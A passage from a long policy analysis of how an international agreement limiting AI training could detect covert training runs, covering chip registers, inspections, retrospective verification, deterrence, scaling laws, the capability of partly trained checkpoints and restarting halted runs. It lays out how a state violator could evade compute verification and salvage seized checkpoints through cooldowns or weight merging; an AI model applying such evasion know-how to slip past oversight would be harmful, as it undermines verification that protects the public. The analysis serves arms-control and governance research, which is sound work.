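Even a good register would start with gaps. Scher and colleagues themselves think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If authorities accounted for 99% of them, between 1,000 and 10,000 would remain. With 1,000 chips, a training run could reach the draft's ban threshold in 12 days, and with 10,000 it would take little more than a day. Sales records show who first bought a chip but not always where it ended up, and the owner of an older chip can decline an update that would report its location.

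So some covert runs will begin, and from then on the other parties depend on discovering them. To help them do so, the draft provides for whistleblower protection and asylum, intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections. But inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of every member of the governing council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other parties would then have to rely on spies, satellites and informants to detect covert runs in the two countries best able to break the agreement.

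A register would still make those discoveries more useful. The claim that midway is too late assumes that the violator has reserve compute on which to continue. In the earlier example, a violator stopped halfway through main training could finish it in about two weeks with another 10,000 chips. If the register had limited it to another 1,000, finishing would take almost five months, during which the other parties could keep searching.

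## The case that detection after completion is still worth having

That search might succeed only after the violator had finished its model. Even then, a government that learned of the model could try to keep the violator from running it on a large scale or training a better one. The prospect of such a discovery might also deter other governments from cheating.

### What a finished model needs

A trained model does nothing until someone runs it, and that takes chips, electricity and staff. The finished weights of the K2-Horizon flagship would fill the memory of about ten H100 chips. More chips let the model work on more tasks at once. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use, a third of what training takes, so

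tokens per second = chips × operations per chip per second × utilization ÷ (2 × weights in use).

Judging by its training compute, the flagship uses about 22 billion weights for each token. Suppose that the chips reach 10% of their top speed, since they generate text less efficiently than they train. One H100 then produces about 2,300 tokens per second. If an AI agent gets through 50 tokens per second while it works on a task, a violator could run roughly these numbers of agents:

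| H100 chips | Agents at work at once |
|---|---|
| 16 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 450,000 |

Automating much of a country's office work would take a site that other parties have a fair chance of finding. But 700 agents could do a lot of harm, for example by searching a rival's software for weaknesses, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 chips unregistered.

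The violator also still has the chips that trained the model. In the earlier example, a site with 10,000 chips finished its model on day 42 and could have been running 450,000 agents on day 43. Late detection limits the use of the model only if it leads the other parties to these chips and to the violator's reserve compute.

The sites running a covertly trained model may be hard to find, because running a model is easier to spread over many ordinary buildings than training one. But searchers have longer to look, since a training run ends in weeks or months, while a model in service uses power for as long as it is worth running. More people also have to know about the model, including those who act on its output, and any of them may talk.

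### A run is only part of a program

A covert training run is a single job with a beginning and an end. It is one part of a covert program, which is everything the violator does to get the AI it wants, including small experiments, failed attempts, main runs and work on the next model.

The policy analyst Gregory Allen drew this distinction in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek had reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of chip time, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. That figure covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments from which the company learned how to train the model.

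DeepSeek-V3's 2,788,000 chip-hours of training would take less than 12 days on 10,000 chips. If V3 had been a secret project on a cluster of that size, an inspector who arrived two weeks after the run began would have missed it. But DeepSeek soon built a reasoning model, R1, on top of V3, and it has since trained V4, so the inspector would still have arrived before those later runs.

How much this helps depends on whether the violator needs more than one run. If the first model already has the forbidden capability, stopping the second is little comfort. If the violator needs several, each gives the other parties another chance. With a probability d of detecting any one run, the probability of having detected the program by the end of the nth run is

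1 − (1 − d)^n.

If each run has a 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 51% after two runs and 83% after five. These figures assume that the chance is independent for each run, which is too optimistic, since satellites that missed a site once will probably miss it again. Still, a long program has to replace staff, buy equipment and repair broken chips, and each of these can expose it.

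### Plan A and its covert project

The fullest case for judging detection at the level of the program is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the forecasting group published in July 2026. It describes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, open their research to each other and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends Plan A rather than predicting it, and assumes that a party may cheat.

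Under the plan, governments would locate nearly all existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says they could trace 98.5% of the chips. The group calculates that a secret military project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

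The AI Futures Project estimates, with an 80% interval, that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it well, and that the United States enforces the plan competently. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's covert project gets about 500,000, or 0.25%.

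That is 50 times as many chips as in the earlier examples. At the same 40% utilization, they could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 14 hours and one with 10^26 FLOP in six days. An inspectorate that needs a month to notice a run would miss both. The other parties could catch this project only between runs or over the course of many.

They would have years to do so if the group is right about how slowly the covert project would advance. The project would have roughly a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, and the group regards compute as a main driver of progress. Plan A is also designed to keep the project well behind the legal laboratories. Those laboratories improve their models mostly by adding chips, while the agreement restricts new algorithms, because a covert project could use a published algorithm but not a rival's data center.

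The group puts the chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The remaining 90% includes projects that stay hidden but never get that far, so it is not the chance that inspectors would find one. The group also expects detection to improve during the agreement. It imagines that by 2040, lie detectors and ways to verify computing work without exposing secrets will have made both sides very confident that no covert project exists. A project that escapes detection in 2030 might be caught in 2036, and the violator cannot know in advance which detection methods it will face.

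These estimates are only a best guess. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

### Whether governments could count the chips in time

This estimate depends on how few chips governments miss. If they found only 95%, the missing 5% would be 10 million H100-equivalents. A single project with all of them would have 20 times the compute of the one in the scenario, or about two-thirds of what the leading laboratories had before the agreement, so it would need less than a decade.

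Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could do much better. Plan A calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, which takes roughly three years in the scenario. But the group concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist. Work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman adds that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries in the supply chain would want something in return for cooperating.

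The verification tools are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments that wanted to pause training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check for cheating. That would be costly, but governments could still count chips, which needs less new technology than checking what the chips compute.

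Export controls are a less encouraging precedent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but the chips still get through. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traces several likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. One importer under American scrutiny had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. The comparison is inexact because China has no reason to help enforce American export controls, whereas under Plan A both governments would have agreed to the count. But a government that planned to cheat would help with the count only where it had nothing to hide.

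The same trade also shows that evidence can turn up late. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, though part of a server's price is for other components. The statistics don't show where the servers are, and officials who want to avoid a dispute could find an innocent explanation for the gap. But investigators can still follow up on the discrepancy long after the shipments have arrived.

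### What records can prove after a run ends

Retrospective verification means checking afterward whether a party kept to the rules. The IAEA has done this for an entire nuclear weapons program. In 1993, South Africa's president disclosed that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. To establish whether any bomb material was missing, IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to compare what the plant could have produced with what South Africa had declared, and found the amounts consistent. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it, which made the work much easier than it would be with a government that was still cheating.

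Yonadav Shavit designed a system of this kind for AI in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the 2023 paper on sampling chips for saved copies of weights. It works in four steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and stores a record that the owner cannot alter.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, the settings, the data and a series of checkpoints.
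3. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read their records and ask the owner which declared run each snapshot came from.
4. To make sure that the transcript is genuine, they repeat short stretches of the training and see whether one checkpoint really leads to the next.

A snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of a violation. The paper's method is meant to let inspectors check for such snapshots without learning the developer's secrets.

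Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, and each of the 1,000 recorded at least one snapshot. The chance that n randomly chosen chips include none of them is about 0.99^n. With 230 chips, this chance falls to 10%, so inspectors have a 90% chance of finding the run. The calculation is the same on the last day of training or two years later, provided the records survive. A violator could destroy the chips, but it would then have to account for 1,000 missing chips.

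Late evidence is better than early evidence for determining how much compute a run used. Early snapshots cannot prove that a run will exceed a compute cap, but a full transcript of the finished run shows how much compute the developer used and on what data. The other parties can then estimate what the model can do and prepare defenses against it. If the developer refuses to hand over a transcript, the snapshot still proves that the chip held an undeclared model.

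Shavit's design deals with training, and Baker and colleagues extend the idea to finished models by having operators keep records of the models they run, the inputs and the outputs. Devices attached to the chips' network connections would independently record fingerprints of the data, short codes that change if the data changes. Inspectors could then pick a few outputs, run the declared model on the same inputs in a secure facility and see whether the results match. If they recheck one computation in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a violator that disguises 1,000 computations and a more than 99% chance of catching one that disguises 5,000. Such records could reveal that a registered data center had been running a secretly trained model at night.

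If inspectors rerun a recorded program and get the recorded output, they have confirmed that the program produced that output, but the program might still be a disguised piece of a training run. Inspectors therefore have to understand what the program does as well as rerun it, or limit how much data and compute any single job can use.

A simpler approach is to keep accounts of computing time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data. The logs are meant to verify that companies are using less compute to make AI more capable, not to expose secret sites. Dean and Larsen do not think logs alone would withstand determined cheating, but they argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, that is 60,000, enough to train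 a model with 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks if the whole error concealed one run. Accounts with that margin could reveal that a company had diverted half its chips, but not that it had diverted 5%.

None of these records can show how many copies of the weights exist or where they are. They also cover only chips that inspectors know about. A secret site would not have the network devices, and its owner might have acquired chips without the built-in software. For such a site, evidence of a finished run would have to come from purchases, electricity bills, former employees or the model's own output.

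### Deterrence by later punishment

Evidence that arrives too late to stop one violation may still prevent others, because a government that is thinking of cheating has to consider what will happen if the truth comes out. Gan's model leaves this out by assuming that nobody can punish a successful breakout. Without that assumption, the threat of later punishment deters cheating if

chance of exposure × penalty > expected gain.

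Suppose a government expects a secret model to be worth $40 billion. Exposure would cost it $100 billion in lost trade and access to chips, and it sees a 60% chance of eventually being exposed. The expected penalty is $60 billion, so the government should expect to lose by cheating. The same would be true at any chance of exposure above 40%, whether the evidence came from a satellite during the run or from a defector three years later.

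However, it must still be possible to impose the penalty when the evidence arrives. According to Friedman, Plan A's creators give their agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If exposure took that long and nobody enforced a broken agreement, the expected penalty in the example would fall to 60% × 52% × $100 billion, or about $31 billion, which is less than the gain from cheating. Leaders who expect to leave office before exposure may discount the penalty even more.

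Deterrence also fails if the model makes its owner too strong to punish, because the penalty is then zero even if exposure is certain. If there is a two-thirds chance that the others will still be able to punish the violator, the expected penalty is 60% × 2/3 × $100 billion, or $40 billion, which equals the expected gain. The violator therefore doesn't need to be sure of escaping punishment, since the threat stops working once the chance of escape exceeds one in three. The gain would probably also be larger than $40 billion, because such a model would be worth far more than an ordinary one. Later punishment can discourage a run that goes somewhat over a cap, but it is a poor defense against a government seeking a decisive lead.

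The AI Futures Project tries to preserve the penalty through what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction." Each side would place data centers where the other could destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada, for example, and American ones in Mongolia. A country that had hidden 0.25% of the world's compute would then risk losing its much larger legal share, even if its rival never found the secret site. Friedman objects that these sites might tempt a government to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm. The threat would also have little effect on a violator whose hidden model had already given it what it wanted.

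### When the finished model does research

A finished model could also shorten the time left to respond. The argument from programs depends on the violator still having a long way to go after its first run, but the violator may use its first model to develop the second faster.

Suppose a covert program has six years of research ahead of it when it finishes a model, and the other parties need two years to discover the model and respond. If the model doubles the speed of research, the program needs three more years and the response comes in time. If the speedup is tenfold, the program needs about seven months and the response comes more than a year too late.

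The size of the speedup would depend on whether the program is short of researchers or chips. It would have plenty of AI researchers, since by the estimate at the start of this section, a tenth of the 500,000 chips in Plan A's covert project could run more than two million agents with a model like the K2-Horizon flagship. But the agents would have to test their ideas on the remaining chips, and the experiments could take as long as before. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to take so long because it thinks compute matters so much. If AI researchers learned to get by with far fewer experiments, the decade could shrink considerably.

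In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can fully take over the work of programmers at AI companies. The group considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins after that point, because a violator would already have a capable AI workforce when it went into hiding. Even a violator that started without one might not have to wait for its run to end, if a mid-training checkpoint was good enough to help with the research.

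## How capable a model is partway through training

Models learn fastest at the start of training. Halfway through main training, a model has usually made most of the benchmark gains it will make in that stage. The shorter stages that follow also add a great deal of capability, and a violator stopped midway has not reached them. The value of its checkpoint therefore depends on how much of the later training the violator can still do.

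### What a scaling law predicts

During training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model assigns the right token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the final losses:

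L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

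The team's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

During a run, the number of weights stays the same while the amount of text grows, so only the last term changes. Each token takes about the same compute, so half the tokens take half the compute of main training.

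| Share of the text seen | Loss (2022 values) | Loss (corrected values) | Typical probability given to the right token (2022 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.08 | 2.07 | 12.4% |
| 25% | 2.01 | 2.02 | 13.3% |
| 50% | 1.97 | 2.00 | 13.9% |
| 100% | 1.94 | 1.97 | 14.4% |

A model that guessed at random among 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. On these figures, about 98% of the total reduction in loss happens in the first tenth of the run.

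Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 paper had rounded its exponents too much and that its fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The correction makes partial models look slightly better, because it narrows the gap between a model a tenth of the way through its text and the finished one from 0.15 to 0.10. The 2022 paper's main advice, that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, held up when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested it.

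### What loss reveals about abilities

A model can gain an important ability while its loss falls by only 0.03, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy to predict. For example, a model learns early that "the United" often precedes "States". The few tokens that determine whether a proof works or a program runs barely affect the average.

Loss is still a better guide to abilities than the number of weights, according to the survey *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). It describes evidence that a model performs no better than chance on some difficult tasks until its loss falls below a critical threshold. If a forbidden capability worked like this, a small difference in the threshold would greatly change when the model gained it. In the example above, with the corrected values, the model would reach a threshold of 2.00 after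 44% of main training and a threshold of 1.98 after 81%. Inspectors would need to know the threshold very precisely to schedule inspections around it.

Researchers disagree about how real these jumps are. Some jumps may come from the way tests are scored. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it solves the problem 60% of the time. A gradual improvement in skill would therefore look like a jump on a test that gives credit only for the final answer. The survey also cites studies that still found sharp jumps when they used continuous measures, so scoring probably doesn't explain all of them.

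### Why a raw checkpoint does worse, and how to fix it

The scaling law describes completed runs, in which developers lowered the learning rate as planned. A checkpoint taken midway through a longer run has seen as much text as a completed run half as long, but its learning rate is still high and its weights have not settled. Hoffmann and colleagues found that such checkpoints have a higher loss than models whose learning rate schedule was set to end at that point. They also found that performance dropped clearly when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

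*EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for exactly 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tests and mathematics.

A violator could recover most of this loss by briefly continuing training while lowering the learning rate, which developers call a cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that keeping the rate constant and lowering it only over the last 20% of the steps gave almost identical results to the then-usual schedule of lowering it gradually throughout the run. On a 20-billion-token run, a cooldown over just 5% of the steps came close to matching the usual schedule.

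The violator with 10,000 chips and a 29-day main training run would finish half of that training in about 14.5 days. On the same chips, a cooldown would add 18 hours if it made up 5% of the shortened run, or 3.6 days if it made up 20%. On only 1,000 chips, the cooldown would take about 8 days or 36 days, respectively. The violator would not have to plan for this, because a constant learning rate lets developers decide late when to end training. The DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon teams already kept their learning rates at the peak for most of main training.

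Merging is cheaper still. Developers take several recent checkpoints and average their weights, without any further training. To see why this resembles a cooldown, consider four checkpoints in a row. The first has weights θ, and the training between them makes three changes, u₁, u₂ and u₃. The average of the four is

θ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃.

The latest change counts least in the average, as it would have if the learning rate had been falling. *WSM* (2025) derives a general rule for weighting the checkpoints in the average to imitate any cooldown curve. The imitation is imperfect because all of these changes happened while the learning rate was high, whereas each step of a real cooldown would have started from a more settled model.

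*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA kept the learning rate constant for most of the first 20 trillion. During that phase, the best merged model beat the latest single checkpoint by 2 to 4 percentage points on average across 12 benchmarks. Each merge combined checkpoints from the previous 125 to 500 billion tokens, at most 2% of the run.

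Without merging, NVIDIA's engineers would have needed separate cooldown runs to find out how good the model was at each stage. They estimate that this could have taken about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the compute for pre-training, for two trials of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion. In tests on a smaller model, however, merging beat cooldowns of about 0.5 trillion tokens but not those of 1 or 1.5 trillion.

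After a government shuts down a covert run, the violator may therefore still be able to merge checkpoints or run a cooldown. Merging takes almost no compute but requires several checkpoints, while a cooldown requires only one checkpoint but also a working cluster. Seizing all but one of the checkpoints would prevent merging but not a cooldown.

### Measured scores of intermediate checkpoints

A few developers publish checkpoints from throughout their runs, so outsiders can test how abilities grow. *ZGCM-1* (2026), from China's Zhongguancun Academy, gives some of the most detailed results. The team trained a model with 7.4 billion weights on 4.19 trillion tokens and tested 54 checkpoints. The table shows averages over groups of five checkpoints. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

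| Share of main training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| About 25% | 48% | 39% | 28% |
| About 60% | 57% | 57% | 36% |
| About 94% | 60% | 59% | 44% |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model's starting score shows almost no knowledge of the material. By 60% of the way through training, the model had made 92% of its total improvement on MMLU, but only 76% of its total improvement in programming. The team used small subsets of most tests, so individual scores are noisy. They also kept the learning rate constant, and merging checkpoints or adding a cooldown would probably have raised the earlier checkpoints' scores a little.

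The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its larger OLMo models. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested them by asking for step-by-step instructions for 7,000 practical goals, such as selling a share in an apartment or glazing nuts. A separate AI model judged whether each answer contained a mistake serious enough to prevent success, and it agreed with human judges about 80% of the time. The table shows the share of answers without such a mistake for two models with 32 billion weights.

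| Point in training | OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of main training | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| 60% | 15.0% | 26.9% |
| End of main training | 17.7% | 31.0% |
| After mid-training | 35.5% | 38.3% |
| After post-training | 40.6% | 43.2% |

A tenth of the way through main training, OLMo 3 32B had reached 71% of its score at the end of that stage, but only 51% of its score after post-training. At the same point, OLMo 2 32B had reached 30% of its post-training score, and it was still below half at the end of main training. A violator caught near the end of main training could therefore have used most of its compute and still have a model much less capable than the finished one.

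Because a model can reach a decent average score early in a run, that score can also understate how much the rest of the run adds. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared a one-billion-weight model trained on 210 billion tokens with an OLMo 2 model of the same size trained on 4 trillion. The first model reached 94% of the second's average benchmark performance with about a nineteenth of the text. However, both scored only slightly above chance on MMLU and below 4% on GSM8K. A model that small cannot learn the harder skills however long it trains, so more text adds little. A frontier model can learn them, so one that had reached 94% of its final average score could still have much to gain from the rest of its run.

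### Abilities that come late or suddenly

The skills an agreement is most likely to cover, such as finding software flaws or doing AI research, depend on programming and long chains of reasoning. In the ZGCM-1 run, these kept improving after general knowledge had nearly leveled off. Between the 60% mark and the end, the model gained less than 3 points on MMLU but 7 in programming. It gained almost 15 on GSM-Symbolic, a test that uses variations on school mathematics problems, although the team used only 50 of its questions.

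Simple abilities also appear before the ones that build on them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on prompts that gave examples of labeled items. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. The larger model also mostly avoided copying when no label was repeated, which the smaller one learned only later. Matching a new item to the right label by its category came last. The larger model could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens, 16% of the way through main training, but the smaller one never learned it. A larger model can therefore have abilities early in training that a smaller one lacks even when fully trained.

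Chance also affects when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, each run with different random starting weights. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, when the model happened to learn the right way of looking up earlier words in the text. The largest model had only 410 million weights, and abilities tend to emerge more reliably in larger models. Even so, a violator could not be sure that its model would gain a particular ability on schedule.

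A later checkpoint is not always better than an earlier one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that the OLMo 3 model with 32 billion weights applied what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. During training, models switched back and forth between repeating memorized patterns and working out an answer from the prompt. In one test, the prompt gave examples with their usual labels reversed, so a model that relied on memory would answer wrongly. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, at least for one of the two model families. Anyone estimating what a seized checkpoint can do would need to test that checkpoint itself, and a violator with several checkpoints could choose the best.

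### What a half-trained model lacks

Despite its name, mid-training comes after the main stage of training, called pre-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a stage between pre-training and post-training that mixes some of the pre-training text with more specialized text, often code, mathematics and examples of instructions. It usually uses more text than post-training but much less than pre-training.

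Mid-training can have a large effect for its size. In the ZGCM-1 run it took 600 billion tokens, about an eighth of all the text. To measure the gains, the team briefly fine-tuned checkpoints from before and after it on the same examples and tested the results:

| Test | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 36% | 74% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 43% | 74% |
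| Following instructions (IFEval) | 30% | 73% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44% | 73% |

The later checkpoint received three passes over the fine-tuning examples and the earlier one two, so mid-training may not deserve all the credit.

OLMo 3 32B did far less training in this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that mid-training and a further stage for handling long documents used 100 billion tokens each, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for main training. Together, the two stages added about 3% to the total text. In the table above, the share of sound instructions rose by 7 points over these two stages, as much as over the last 80% of main training. Another set of results in Chang and colleagues' paper shows a gain of only 3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain for this model. For OLMo 2 32B, both sets show a gain of about 17 points.

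Ordinary benchmarks can miss these improvements. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that scores on several older benchmarks fell slightly during mid-training, which discouraged the developers until they added harder tests. Those tests showed that the model had improved sharply in mathematics, science and logic.

Main training alone produces a program that continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write three more questions. Post-training corrects this, but the boundary between main training and post-training is getting less clear because developers now introduce some of the same material earlier. *K2-Horizon* reports that instruction data in mid-training let its flagship follow instructions about as well as models that had full post-training. If a violator did the same, its model would be usable sooner.

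The final stages of training can outweigh a large difference in main training. After post-training, the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights gave sound instructions 27% of the time. The model with 32 billion weights did so only 18% of the time at the end of main training, although it had used about seven times as much compute. A violator that stopped early and took a smaller model through the final stages might get more use from it than from a larger model that had not gone through them.

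Reinforcement learning may matter most for making a model reliable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied it to checkpoints of small models and found that the more they received, the more often they solved a problem in one attempt. For all but the smallest model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly, so the training had mostly made the models more consistent at problems they could already solve occasionally. If the same holds for large models, someone with a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning could make up for part of the missing training by letting the model try each problem many times, as long as correct answers are easy to recognize. They are easy to recognize when the task is to write a program that breaks into a computer, but not when it is to write a research plan.

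### What "halfway" means when post-training is large

Post-training once used so little of the compute that a run was nearly over when pre-training ended. This is no longer true for some models. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the AI coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the underlying model. Most leading developers don't publish how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training.

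SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If that is right, a violator might be able to reach a forbidden capability from a checkpoint that only matches an older base model, though it would still need the data, skills and compute for extensive post-training.

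Research on how best to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning gives only rough guidance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested different splits of a fixed total budget on small models. With small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for starting it from a weaker model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in a model with 20 million weights rose from 5% to 32%. Using a simplified mathematical model, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that pre-training should get the most compute, but that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result comes from anything close to the size of a frontier model.

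The split changes what inspectors would find if they stopped a run after exactly half of its total compute:

| Share of compute for post-training | What exists when the run is 50% complete |
|---|---|
| 5% | A raw model 53% of the way through main training |
| 32% | A raw model 74% of the way through main training |
| 50% | A raw model that has finished main training |
| 60% | A model that has finished main training and 17% of post-training |

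Reinforcement learning also takes longer for the same amount of compute, because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's top speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning is half as efficient.

Suppose the violator with 10,000 chips splits its 10^25 FLOP evenly between main training and reinforcement learning. Main training takes 14 days at 40% utilization, and reinforcement learning takes 29 days at 20%. After 14 days, the run is 50% complete by compute but only a third complete by time. Inspectors would still have a month to stop the run, but the model they caught would be a complete base model, possibly with some reinforcement learning, rather than one still learning basic facts.

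### Lost compute as lost time

Converting the missing compute into months of algorithmic progress helps compare a partial model with a finished one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, and uses it to estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

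Suppose that a run stops at a fraction f of its planned compute. The violator could get the full run's result from that amount of compute once algorithms had become 1 ÷ f times as efficient. At a sixfold yearly improvement, this takes t years, where 6^t = 1 ÷ f, so

t = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln 6.

A run stopped halfway loses ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.39 years, or almost five months. The second column below applies this formula, which assumes that a partial model is as good as one planned from the start for the same compute. That is only roughly true, even after a cooldown. The other two columns adjust for this with the corrected scaling law.

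| Fraction complete | Months lost, by compute alone | Adjusted, 20 tokens per weight | Adjusted, 570 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| 25% | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The third column uses Chinchilla's proportions. A model with 70 billion weights has a loss of 2.07 after training on a tenth of its text. A smaller model designed for a shorter run could reach the same loss with about 6% of the full run's compute instead of 10%, because the large model has been trained on too little text to make good use of its size. Stopping such a run early therefore sets the violator back somewhat more than the lost compute suggests.

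The last column uses the proportions of ZGCM-1, which was trained on about 570 tokens per weight. Developers often train small models for this long because small models are cheap to run. Late in such a run, more text brings little improvement, so losing the second half sets the developer back only about two months. This column extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the data used to fit it, which came from runs of at most 500 billion tokens. Like the rest of the table, it also covers only what the model learns from predicting text, and the OLMo and ZGCM-1 results show how much the last stages of training can add.

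The rate of algorithmic progress matters as much. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, every delay would be about 1.6 times as long, so stopping a run halfway would set the violator back nearly eight months, and stopping it a tenth of the way through would set it back about two years. An agreement that restricted research on algorithms could slow progress further and make lost compute harder to replace. If AI systems sped up the research, the delays would shrink. The formula also assumes that the violator can use new algorithms as soon as anyone has them, but a secret program might have to discover many of them for itself.

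The table shows the delay, in months, for a violator that has to wait for better algorithms because it cannot get more computing power. A violator that kept its checkpoint and had enough computing power in reserve could finish the run much sooner.

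## Whether a halted run can be copied and finished elsewhere

After a government shuts down a covert run, the violator may still have a copy of the weights, the full saved state of the run, or only its know-how. The weights are enough to run the model. The full state adds the optimizer state and a record of training progress, so training can resume from the same step. Know-how includes the training text, the code, the settings and the lessons of failed attempts. With know-how alone, the violator has to train from the beginning but will make fewer mistakes.

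The optimizer state matters less than one might expect from its size, since the K2-Horizon team discarded theirs midway through training and carried on. If a government seized every full checkpoint but missed one copy containing only the weights, it would probably delay the violator by just a few hours.

Marin, an open AI project that began at Stanford, describes a good example of know-how in its retrospective on training a model with 8 billion weights. When the team lowered the learning rate further than before, the model's prediction error slowly began to rise. Resetting the optimizer state didn't help. The team eventually found that the weights in the output layer were growing out of control, and fixed the problem with a small penalty on the output. Anyone who worked on the run could remember this fix, because it is a single setting. Marin also published it, as open projects do with much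 of what they learn.

### How long copying takes

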